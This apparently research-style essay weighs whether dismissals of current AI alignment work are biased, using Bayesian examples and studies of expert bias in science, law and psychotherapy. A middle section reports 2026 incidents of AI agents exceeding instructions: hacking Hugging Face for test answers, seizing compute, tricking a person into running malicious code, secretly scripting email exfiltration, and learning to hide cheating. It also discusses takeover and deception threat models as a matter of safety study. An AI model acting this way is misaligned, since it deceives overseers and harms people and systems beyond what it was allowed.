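A motive affects how much a listener should learn from hearing the claim. Suppose a reader gives 30% credence (the probability the reader assigns) to the claim that almost all existing alignment work is worthless for controlling superintelligent systems. A speaker then asserts it. How far the reader should move depends on how likely this speaker was to say so if the claim were true, compared with how likely if it were false. By Bayes' rule,

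P(true | asserted) = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

where a is the probability that the speaker asserts the claim if it is true and b is the probability that the speaker asserts it if it is false. All the numbers below are invented.

| Speaker | a | b | a/b | Reader's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would say it whatever the facts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 30% |
| Has a stake in the claim | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% |
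| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 77% |

The speaker's stake makes a large difference, but only by removing support that the claim would otherwise have received. It doesn't lower the reader's estimate below the starting 30% unless it makes the speaker more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true, and a wish for money or recruits doesn't usually have that effect.

Several speakers with a stake in a claim can together provide good evidence for it if they judge independently. Five people like the one in the second row would raise the reader's confidence to about 76%. But speakers who learned the claim from one another provide little more evidence than one speaker would, and Wentworth's 2024 post relied on Soares's arguments from 2022.

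Statements against interest are informative for the same reason. If the speaker in the second row looks at the evidence and declines to make the claim, the reader's probability that it is true should drop to about 10%, because someone with that stake would have made it nine times out of ten if it were true.

This arithmetic applies only to bare assertions. If the speaker gives an argument that the reader can check, the reader no longer needs to trust the speaker. But few readers can check all of an argument about alignment. If Kunda is right that a motive changes what comes to mind, a speaker with a stake in the conclusion may make only accurate statements without mentioning the evidence against it. A suspicious reader should therefore look for what the speaker left out.

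### The case for dismissing most current work

The case begins with today's AI systems, which people can correct. When a chatbot behaves badly, its developers notice, retrain it and release a better version. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between the time before an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone and resist changes to its goals, and the time after. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try."

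Methods that pass every test beforehand could still fail afterwards. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers works only while people can judge the answers, as Aschenbrenner argued in *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*. A system that understands its situation might also behave well during tests because it expects people to change it if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, since developers trained it until it sounded friendly.

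MIRI also expects developers to have little time to study AI systems that are only slightly stronger than they are. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to its case, points to the board game Go, where AI went in a year from never beating a professional in a match to never losing one. AI could pass through the human range as quickly in research and strategy.

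This would show that current methods are not enough, but concluding that the research is worthless takes two further beliefs, which the 2026 post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* sets out. The first is that much current work won't usefully extend to controlling superintelligence, and may even make people overconfident. The second is that success requires some abstract advance that only a few researchers are working on, or that nobody has thought of yet. On that view, alignment resembles P versus NP, the open problem of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and more people and money won't help much until someone finds a new way to think about it.

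That post disputes the second belief. It argues that safety in most fields comes from adding precautions, analysing failures and patching edge cases until the result is good enough, and that AI safety will probably be more like aviation safety than cryptography. Its rough guess is that alignment is 10 to 20% done after something like 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work. But it says the work probably won't be finished in time, and it doesn't rule out a missing idea as important to alignment as thermodynamics was to steam engines.

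His percentage can't settle the disagreement, because it depends on which work he counts as progress. Someone who holds both beliefs would conclude from the same history that alignment has barely begun. The totals are also rough, since he got most of them by asking language models for estimates, and different models consistently gave different answers.

### Does practice on weaker systems carry over?

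The usual reply is that AI won't jump suddenly from controllable to uncontrollable. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in the same middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people notice problems and fix them. They say OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, watched what went wrong and patched it, without finding a "solution" to alignment.

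A comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a post about the same book, adds that no level of intelligence is enough by itself for world domination, because the outcome also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. There may be a wide range of intelligence levels at which AI systems outdo human experts but still can't take over.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute the analogy with evolution that Soares relied on in 2022. Natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network. They think it is closer to how a person learns within one lifetime, and people who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest predictably come to condemn it.

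If they are right, there is one less reason to expect training to fail. But a system might still learn to hide its mistakes, and the analogy with human learning is only partly reassuring on this point, since children learn to hide things from their parents. A long middle period helps only if people can see what is going wrong during it.

The value of work on current models therefore depends heavily on how likely the sudden jump is, and some researchers treat it as one possibility among several. One of the people Soares had imagined arguing with in 2022 replied that he put perhaps 20% on Soares's picture. Another participant wrote that his plans hardly addressed the scenario because he thought it unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the scenarios he expected. Work on current models could be useless if Soares is right and still be worth doing, because he may be wrong. For someone who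 gives the jump a 20% chance, work that would be useless with it and fully useful without it keeps 80% of its expected value.

### Aligning only the first superintelligent systems

Many incrementalists plan to align only systems slightly stronger than people, then use those to align the next generation. One commenter on *PSA* described this as "building the plane as we fly it". If the plan works, methods that would fail on a vastly superhuman system are still valuable, because nobody will have to use them on one.

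The plan needs the first generation to have enough time to solve the next problem before somebody builds the next generation. It also needs incremental methods to keep working, and the same commenter thought there was a real chance that they would break down during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems.

Using AI systems to align their successors also requires people to trust the research that the first generation produces. A system aiming for a high score on its alignment research has little reason to report a flaw that its supervisors would miss. Alignment research is also awkward to hand over because there is no agreed measure of progress in it, even when people do it. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* expresses hope that nearly aligned systems could supply millions of person-years of work, with people left to plan, check and replicate it, but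 also discomfort with letting such systems align themselves unsupervised.

Work on supervising current models might help with that checking. If it does, even a researcher who thinks only the far-future problem matters should give it some weight.

### Part of a solution

A method can fall well short of a solution and still contribute to one. In the comments under Wentworth's 2024 post, one reader compared his argument with older objections to neural networks. Some language researchers had insisted that these networks learned surface patterns and so had made no progress on real understanding. The reader agreed that something was missing but thought there had still been progress. The reader also said that at least 90% of papers at a leading machine-learning conference were useless for building general AI, yet the field had advanced alarmingly fast.

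Wentworth agreed that 90% of anything is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work was also the most popular. He proposed asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved and other things had changed unpredictably. The reader answered that the papers that mattered most for AI's capabilities had not been popular either, and that when GPT-2 came out nobody could be sure whether it was a step towards general AI or an amusement.

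When pressed on particular lines of research, Wentworth called four of them basically useless in practice for aligning much smarter systems, including work on supervising AI and experiments that build deliberately misaligned models. But he gave interpretability a little weight, saying it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

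Some dismissals also sound more sweeping than the speaker intends. In an older LessWrong argument over Yudkowsky's opinion of the field, one researcher took him to mean that nearly everyone else was doing worthless work and only pretending to care. A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky meant the whole field's work, including MIRI's, was far too little for the size of the problem. The researcher accepted the correction.

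The value of a partial solution depends on how it combines with the missing parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incremental work has a 50% chance of achieving its aim and theorists have an independent 5% chance of finding a missing idea. If alignment needs both, the chance of success is 2.5%. Raising the incremental chance by ten percentage points adds half a point to that, and raising the theorists' chance by ten points adds five. If either would be enough alone, the chance of success is 52.5%, and the same ten-point increase adds 9.5 points for incremental work and five for theory.

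So a reader who thinks the missing idea is necessary and unlikely to be found has a good reason to prefer theory, by a factor of ten in this example. Incremental work still has some value, which falls to zero only if nobody will ever find the idea, and in that case theory is hopeless too.

### Evidence from models that behave well

By 2026 some people who had worried about alignment thought current methods were nearly enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment.

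Garriga-Alonso gave two main reasons. The first is that models learn a good deal about human values from the human text they train on, which many researchers in the 2010s had not expected. The second is that progress has been smooth and expensive, so he doesn't expect any single new model to give its owner a decisive advantage, and he thinks people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. He gave up a job because of this view, which makes him more credible than someone whose job depended on saying it, but his claim is still a forecast about systems that nobody has built.

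Several researchers who are also pleased with current models draw a different conclusion. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about later ones. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit known for work on AI control, said that basic methods for supervising stronger systems had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people.

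Hubinger and Leike's employer sells these models and would benefit if everyone thought alignment was solved, but their own teams would then be harder to justify. The two mostly agree with Garriga-Alonso about how today's models behave, but not about how far that behaviour will continue. More examples of good behaviour from equally capable models won't do much to resolve that disagreement.

### Evidence from agents that exceeded their instructions

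The incidents of 2026 gave the other side more to cite. In the best known, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test answers. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

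OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Paul Christiano was more alarmed. In lectures he gave in November, published with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. It lacked two main steps, because the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control.

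Both descriptions can be accurate. In the scenario that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, an AI system harms people as a side effect of pursuing something else, so calling the attack a by-product doesn't make it reassuring. The attack also doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, because agents strongly driven to pass a test would have done the same.

Other cases vary a good deal in how much they prove:

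- Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. This is close to the deception that the case for dismissal predicts, though it happened in a test.
- In July a small Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, according to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, so careless instructions may explain more of this than any wish to escape control.
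- Mint also reports that an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack when it recognised that its target was a real organisation. Anthropic took this as a sign of safer behaviour and said that firm conclusions would need more testing.
- On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to help models resist prompt injection, which is an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. It was uncertain about this.

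If OpenAI's guess about the email scripts is right, a safety measure produced a new kind of misbehaviour. Christiano's lectures describe a similar problem with cheating. Training leads models to pursue high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. That weakens the argument from GPT-1 to GPT-5, since a model that hides its cheating better can look just like one that has stopped.

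Late discovery of failures counts against the more confident incrementalists, because developers can't learn from failures they haven't noticed. In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, and Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company neither discovered nor disclosed those two until months later.

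Events in 2026 also weaken one premise of the dismissal, that current models are too simple to deceive anyone or escape a test, and so can teach researchers little about systems that can. Models did some of these things that year, so researchers now have real examples to study and can find out which fixes work. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built with "our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. Someone could fully agree with him and see that as a reason to put more people on current models.

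The incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because that would require knowing how many runs they completed while following their instructions. The number of reports also rises as companies deploy more agents and search their records more thoroughly. The incidents can't show what a system would do if it could outwit everyone supervising it either, because according to Leike, nobody has such a system to observe.

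The Bayesian calculation shows why many incidents have changed few minds. A reader who starts with 30% credence in the dismissal might think a year like 2026 had a 90% chance of happening if the dismissal were true and a 70% chance if it were false, since incrementalists also expected failures along the way. The incidents should then raise that reader's credence only to about 36%. Evidence on which the two sides made different predictions would change it more, and a later section covers how to find such evidence.

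### Who has to prove what

Since no existing evidence covers systems far more capable than people, much depends on who has the burden of proof. One of Yudkowsky's critics in the older LessWrong argument said it fell on MIRI. People who propose practical alignment work usually explain how it is supposed to help, so someone who claims that all of it will fail should explain why each attempt will. A blanket dismissal covers the work of hundreds of people using many methods, and it is false if any of that work turns out to be useful.

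The burden of proof is different for the decision to build a superintelligent system, because a failure might be permanent. Developers should have to show that their methods work, rather than critics having to prove otherwise. According to Transformer, Russell has said that companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors.

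People sometimes argue successfully that superintelligence shouldn't be built yet, then act as if they had shown that research on current safety methods is worthless. If developers can't show that those methods are safe enough for superintelligence, that is a good reason not to build it yet, but it doesn't settle whether a funder should stop paying for research on them. Christiano, who helped invent training models on human ratings, treats the two questions separately. He calls the existing fixes "promising but partial" and thinks the world should probably slow down now. He also leads the Alignment Research Center, whose theoretical work Wiblin describes as a backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

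## Do experts in other fields judge rival schools unfairly?

When Soares and Wentworth dismissed other people's alignment research, nobody could check whether they were right. Researchers in other fields have been able to study such judgements more easily, because they could control what each expert read, or compare an opinion with a judge's ruling, patients' symptoms or the publications that followed a grant application. Most of them found that experts rate work more highly when it fits their views. But reviewers can also be harsher on work close to their own, and knowing a subject well can bias a judgement and improve it at the same time.

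### Believers and sceptics read the same experiment

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, asked scientists on opposite sides of the argument about telepathy to judge a piece of research. According to Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, using addresses from parapsychological and sceptical organisations. About 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied, or roughly 74 and 39 people.

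Each respondent read an invented but realistic report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send an image by telepathy to another who is in mild sensory isolation. Koehler varied the quality of the report by changing details such as how the experimenters randomised and how they kept the sender and receiver apart. He also varied whether the experiment had found evidence of telepathy. Respondents answered nine questions about the report on a seven-point scale and then wrote comments.

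Both groups gave higher ratings to reports whose results agreed with their beliefs. The sceptics did so somewhat more than the parapsychologists, but that difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10) and could easily be chance. But only the sceptics' written comments reflected the difference in quality between the studies. They criticised the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticised both equally.

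In Koehler's other study, 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences showed the same preference for results that agreed with their beliefs, and it was stronger among students with strong beliefs. In both studies the preference was larger for general judgements, such as how good the methods were overall, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

The survey of practising scientists was small, with 39 sceptics spread over four versions of the report, or about ten readers per version. People who join a society for or against parapsychology, and then return a questionnaire about it, probably hold firmer views than most scientists. *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* reports a much larger online experiment, in which 711 academic psychologists stated their belief in subjects such as astrology and then rated short research abstracts.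 The paper's subtitle describes the result as further evidence of confirmation bias in psychology.

### Is it unfair to doubt a surprising result?

Koehler himself thought the pattern might be "normatively defensible", meaning that a reasonable person could show it too. Someone who is almost sure that telepathy doesn't exist has good reason to suspect that an experiment that found it went wrong somewhere.

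Suppose that a reader thinks a given experiment has an 80% chance of being sound. A sound experiment reports telepathy 90% of the time if telepathy exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A flawed one reports it half the time either way. These numbers are invented. If p is the reader's probability that telepathy exists, then after a positive result

P(sound | positive) = 0.8(0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)) / [0.8(0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)) + 0.2 × 0.5]

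and the calculation after a negative result has the same form.

| Reader's belief in telepathy beforehand | Chance the experiment was sound, after it finds telepathy | Chance it was sound, after it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 60% |
| 1% | 32% | 88% |

Neither reader in this example prefers a particular result, and both follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they still disagree about the quality of the same experiment. The sceptic's opinion also depends more on the result, because the sceptic began with the more extreme belief. It changes by 56 points between the two columns, compared with 27 for the believer's. This could explain why Koehler's sceptics were more swayed by results than his parapsychologists, if they really were.

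The Bayesian defence of marking a study down for its result works best when the reader can't see what the experimenters did. It doesn't excuse a reader who rates a description of the randomisation lower because of the result, since that description is the same whatever the experiment found. Koehler's readers did make this kind of mistake, though to a smaller degree.

A reader can also count one belief twice. The sceptic above may reasonably conclude that a positive experiment was probably flawed. But citing the large number of flawed experiments as a separate reason to doubt telepathy would be an error, because the doubt is what made them look flawed. A theorist who thinks findings from current AI models can't carry over to superintelligent ones could make the same error. He might judge a hopeful experiment weak because of its conclusion, then list the weakness of such experiments among his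 reasons for thinking the whole approach worthless.

*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies in which 4,010 participants judged research on politically sensitive questions. Some rated a study's quality before learning whether its result suited their party, and their ratings served as the benchmark. Participants who already knew the result departed from this benchmark, and their preferences and prior beliefs each biased them independently. This is evidence against the objection, discussed by Kunda, that prior beliefs alone explain self-serving conclusions. However, the participants were members of the public with political loyalties, and scientists judging work in their own field might be less biased.

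### Giving people a side at random

Scientists choose their schools, which makes it hard to tell whether a school changed someone's judgement or attracted people who already judged that way. Experiments on legal disputes avoid this problem. In a series of studies in the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned each participant the role of plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit.

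The case concerned a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and the plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both sides read the same 27 pages of facts and testimony, and knew this. They then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading those pages, and earned money or points towards their grade if they guessed accurately. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as large as defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute instead of settling.

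The bias disappeared when participants read the papers first and learned their side only just before negotiating. This suggests that taking a side had changed how people read the evidence. If they had only been exaggerating to get a better deal, they should have done so whenever they learned their side.

Spamann (2024) reviews the legal research and says that other researchers replicated the result in 2019. He also describes evidence that practising lawyers' predictions favour their own clients, but he repeats the objection that lawyers have some choice over which side to work for. A lawyer who takes only cases she believes in will be optimistic about them even if the role does not bias her.

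The experimenters also tried warning people about the bias. The warning changed neither their guesses nor the number of settlements. Participants who had heard about the bias expected the other side to show it and thought they themselves were immune. This is discouraging for alignment, where many people know the literature on motivated reasoning and quote it at each other.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

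In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tried something more demanding with 98 business students at Chicago and Pennsylvania, again using the motorcycle case. After reading the case papers, about half the pairs received a note saying that disputants often overlook the weak points of their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked them to write down those weak points. The other side did not see the lists.

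The pairs had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. Their results affected their grades.

| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of five-minute periods to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |

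All of these differences were statistically significant. Babcock and colleagues concluded that participants who thought about their own weaknesses showed no self-serving bias. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the $4,676 gap has a standard error of $6,091. The true average gap could plausibly be zero or as much as $17,000.

The measure is also a gap between two people's guesses, which can narrow without either guess becoming more accurate. The judge had awarded $30,560, so two guesses of $60,000 would count as perfect agreement despite being almost twice the right answer. Agreement is valuable in itself in a lawsuit because it saves legal fees, but two schools in a scientific dispute could agree and both be wrong.

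Babcock and colleagues discussed other limits. Their participants were students, though the researchers cited evidence that experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts have similar biases. Participants might also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see, since the note came close to stating it. But warnings alone had failed before, so writing the list probably contributed to the effect. This fits earlier experiments, in which people became less overconfident when they listed arguments against their own predictions, and stopped interpreting mixed evidence in their own favour when told to consider the opposite.

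Later reports are less encouraging. Disputing's *cognitive errors in ligation*, a guest post on a legal blog, summarises a study that found people's goals in lawsuits unrealistic. Asking them to consider weaknesses that could defeat those goals did not make them better calibrated. Mondaq's *do lawyers experience unconscious bias in evaluating client positions* reports a similar conclusion from a researcher named Jeklic, who thinks that lawyers are biased towards their own side, that they notice this bias in others but not in themselves, and that both habits are hard to correct.

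One possible reason for the difference is that the students had held their side for less than an hour, while a lawyer may have spent months on a case for a client who wants to hear that it is strong. If so, the exercise should help most before people commit to a side, and it may help less with an alignment researcher ten years into an agenda, who is more like the lawyer.

### When investigators test their own therapy

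Participants in the lawsuit experiments had no influence on the judge's award, but researchers who test a method usually influence the result because they design the trial. Psychotherapy researchers have studied this problem closely, because many trials in their field compare one school's therapy with another's, and members of one of the schools often run them.

Psychotherapy researchers call an investigator's belief that one treatment is better "allegiance", and it usually goes with a belief in the theory behind the treatment. They infer it from publications. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* describes a review of 146 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. The reviewers counted investigators as allied to a therapy if the investigators had developed it, trained or supervised the therapists who delivered it, or advocated it. If a report gave too little information,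 the reviewers checked whether it cited earlier work by the same investigators that had found the therapy worked.

The largest estimate of the effect comes from Luborsky and colleagues (1999). According to Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016), that study found that investigators' allegiances explained 69% of the variance in the results of trials comparing psychotherapies. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.83, which would mean that a reader could predict much of a trial's result from its investigators' names.

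Later estimates are far smaller. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome. This corresponds to about 7% of the variance, a tenth of the 1999 figure. The association held across treatments, patient groups and ways of measuring allegiance. However, it varied with whether the meta-analysts were themselves committed to the idea that allegiance biases research, so allegiance apparently affects research on allegiance too.

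A correlation doesn't show that allegiance distorts trials. Investigators may prefer a therapy because it works better, in which case their trials should favour it. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* also distinguishes allegiance as a possible confounding factor from allegiance as a proven cause.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether researchers' preference for a therapy, called allegiance, predicts results only because the preferred therapy is better. They took 29 comparisons, from 20 studies, between versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder that they regarded as equally effective. If allegiance only reflected which therapy was better, it should not have predicted the results, but it explained 12% of the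 variance in them.

This is good evidence of bias if the versions really were equal. But Munder and colleagues measured allegiance from the research reports, which investigators write after they have the results, so some investigators may have sounded more committed to a therapy because it had just done well.

Another possibility is that allied investigators run weaker trials. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* examined this in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, scoring features such as randomisation and whether therapists in both groups had similar caseloads. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) found that the strength of the link between allegiance and outcome depended on the quality of the methods.

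The most recent test is Schünemann and colleagues' own paper, which found no clear evidence that investigators' allegiance to a therapy affected outcomes. They reanalysed 50 studies comparing humanistic therapies (which emphasise empathy and the client's own experience) with other approaches. Only 10% of the studies had investigators allied to the humanistic side. In many, the humanistic therapy served as a comparison group for a treatment the investigators preferred, and only about half of the humanistic treatments met the criteria for a genuine, properly delivered therapy. Schünemann and colleagues had registered their plan in advance and expected allegiance to matter, but it was a significant factor in only two of five comparisons.

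Their estimates support the allegiance hypothesis more than that conclusion suggests. At the end of treatment, humanistic and other therapies differed by 0.32 standard deviations in symptom severity where investigators were allied against the humanistic therapy, and by 0.13 where they weren't or their allegiance was unclear. With 47 studies, the gap between these figures could be chance (p = 0.14). At follow-up, with 30 studies, the figures were 0.37 and 0.16, and the gap was just significant (p = 0.04). There seems to be a moderate effect, but the sample was too small to measure it well.

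Schünemann and colleagues had argued for the effect before they looked for it, so a careful reader will give more weight to their failure to find clear evidence of it. In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) imagines two scientists who have each spent years publishing in favour of opposite theories, and asks whether a result should count for more when it comes from the one whose theory it contradicts.

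### Reviewers and the results they hoped for

Peer reviewers decide what a field publishes and funds, so bias among them has wider effects than bias in a single trial. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical methods but positive, negative, mixed, or no results. Reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical perspective. They also agreed poorly with one another, so an author's chances depended a good deal on which reviewer the editor picked.

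Some of what looks like loyalty to a school may be a general preference for positive results. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised experiment by Emerson and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a paper on a clinical trial. The paper's two versions differed only in whether they reported a positive finding or no difference between treatments. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version. They also found more errors in the no-difference version and gave its identical methods lower marks.

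This bias may be shrinking, or it may be weaker where people are watching for it. A later field experiment with reviewers for a 2015 conference, covered in Discover, found a smaller effect than the few earlier studies of similar design. The researchers noted that the organisers were unusually committed to open science and that their reviewers may have been more willing than most to give null results a fair hearing. This seems at odds with the finding that warnings did not help litigants. But a community that has changed its norms differs from a person who has just read a warning, and conference reviewers have no client to please.

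### Closeness can help, favour or punish

Mahoney and Emerson tested how reviewers reacted to results. Three large studies of real reviews have measured how close reviewers were to the person or subject under review, and their findings seem to conflict.

Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health. She treated an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Because permanent committee members had more influence than temporary ones, she could compare applicants who were related to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent ones. She measured the quality of each application, including rejected ones, by the publications and citations associated with it.

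Reviewers with a connection to an applicant showed favouritism, raising the applicant's chance of funding whatever the quality of the application. They were also better at telling good applications in their area from bad ones. Li estimated that the second effect slightly outweighed the first, so a rule excluding all such reviewers might make funding decisions worse.

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found the opposite of favouritism. They ran a grant competition at a research university and assigned evaluators to proposals at random, so no one could choose to review a friend or an enemy. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues thought this came from the limits of how people evaluate new ideas and did not look like evaluators protecting their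 private interests. A specialist knows more ways for a project in her own area to fail. Because many people scored each proposal, the study can show that evaluators closer to a proposal's field disagreed with those further from it, but not who was right.

*The Sociology of Scientific Validity* (Teplitskiy et al., 2018) examined reviews of neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Reviewers favored authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network. Even distant reviewers were more favorable than very distant ones, though both had little to gain from helping the author. Teplitskiy and colleagues inferred that much of the effect came from real disagreements between schools of thought about what good science looks like, so barring close colleagues from reviewing would not remove it.

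These findings can all be true, because closeness meant something different in each study. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness of topic, Teplitskiy and colleagues measured professional connections, and Li used citations, which reflect some of both. Two people can work on the same topic and belong to opposing schools, as many interpretability researchers do. A reviewer may well be lenient towards work from her own school and harsh towards work on her own topic, so there is no single answer to whether experts favour their own field.

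### What carries over to AI safety

The lawsuit experiments are the best reason to expect some bias in every camp. Holding an assigned role for less than an hour changed what people thought a judge would do. Alignment researchers hold their roles for years, and their friends, reputations and salaries depend on them. The telepathy survey found bias on both sides of the dispute, including the side closer to the scientific mainstream, so people who dismiss agent foundations should not assume that only the theorists are biased.

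The amount of bias among AI safety researchers needs to be measured separately. Researchers choose camps based on what they already believe, as lawyers may choose cases, so a difference between two camps' ratings reflects both selection and bias. The experiments here can't show how much each contributes.

Koehler found that readers' own beliefs swayed their general judgements of research more than their specific ones. "Almost nobody is working on the real problem" is about as general as a judgement about research can be. The claim that a particular training method fails once people can't check the answers is more specific, and others can examine it. Koehler's finding suggests that a camp's specific criticisms of its rivals deserve more trust than its overall verdict on them.

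The psychotherapy findings apply most clearly to experimental work on current models. AI safety teams often invent a method, test it themselves and choose what to compare it with. Readers of such a comparison could ask, as Schünemann and colleagues did about humanistic therapy, whether the rival method got a serious attempt or was included so that it would lose. Theoretical work has no equivalent trials, so it avoids this bias but also lacks results that could show a partisan to be wrong.

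The biggest difference between these fields and AI safety is that they have more outcomes to check judgments against. These included the award in the lawsuit, publications and citations in Li's study, and symptom scales in the therapy trials. Even so, psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades about whether allegiance distorts their trials, with estimates of its share of the variance running from 7% to 69%. An alignment researcher can measure whether a probe detects a hidden goal in a model that exists today. But nobody can yet test whether the probe would work on a system far more capable than people, and most of the sweeping dismissals are about that.

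This also limits what the listing exercise could do. A theorist could list the ways findings from current models might carry over, and an interpretability researcher could list the reasons they might not, before either judged the quality of the other's work. The exercise takes a few minutes. The evidence for it is one experiment with 49 pairs of students, and some later reports found that it fails. Published dismissals sometimes include similar concessions, as Soares's and Wentworth's did. But readers see these beside a conclusion the writer had already reached, whereas the business students wrote their lists before they made their guesses.

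The studies also provide little evidence about judgments that rival work has zero value. Koehler's scale ran from one to seven, and nobody asked a reviewer whether a rival school's entire output was worthless. Bias would have to be very large to produce such a verdict on its own. In the invented field of 20 insiders and 500 outsiders, suppose the fair weight for outsiders is 0.1 and bias halves it to 0.05. Effective resources fall from 70 to 45, and with logarithmic returns the insiders' next hire looks about 1.6 times as valuable as it should. Whatever the fair weight, halving it can never make the hire look more than twice as valuable as it should. Cutting the weight from 0.1 to zero makes the hire look 3.5 times as valuable. Someone who blames a claim of zero entirely on bias must therefore think either that bias eliminated a substantial weight, a much larger effect than these experiments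 measured, or that the fair weight was already small.

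## What do researchers and funders gain by ranking one agenda above another?

People in AI safety stand to gain different things by ranking one agenda above another, depending on where they work, and those gains don't all favour the same ranking.

### Non-profits, companies and careers

Independent non-profits depend on grants, and for years the field's largest grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), looked for neglected work. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes the funder's traditional approach as "marginalist", meaning that it moves money between areas until the last dollar does about as much good in one as in another. Such a funder would rather support one of the very few organisations facing the real problem than an equally good one in a crowded field.

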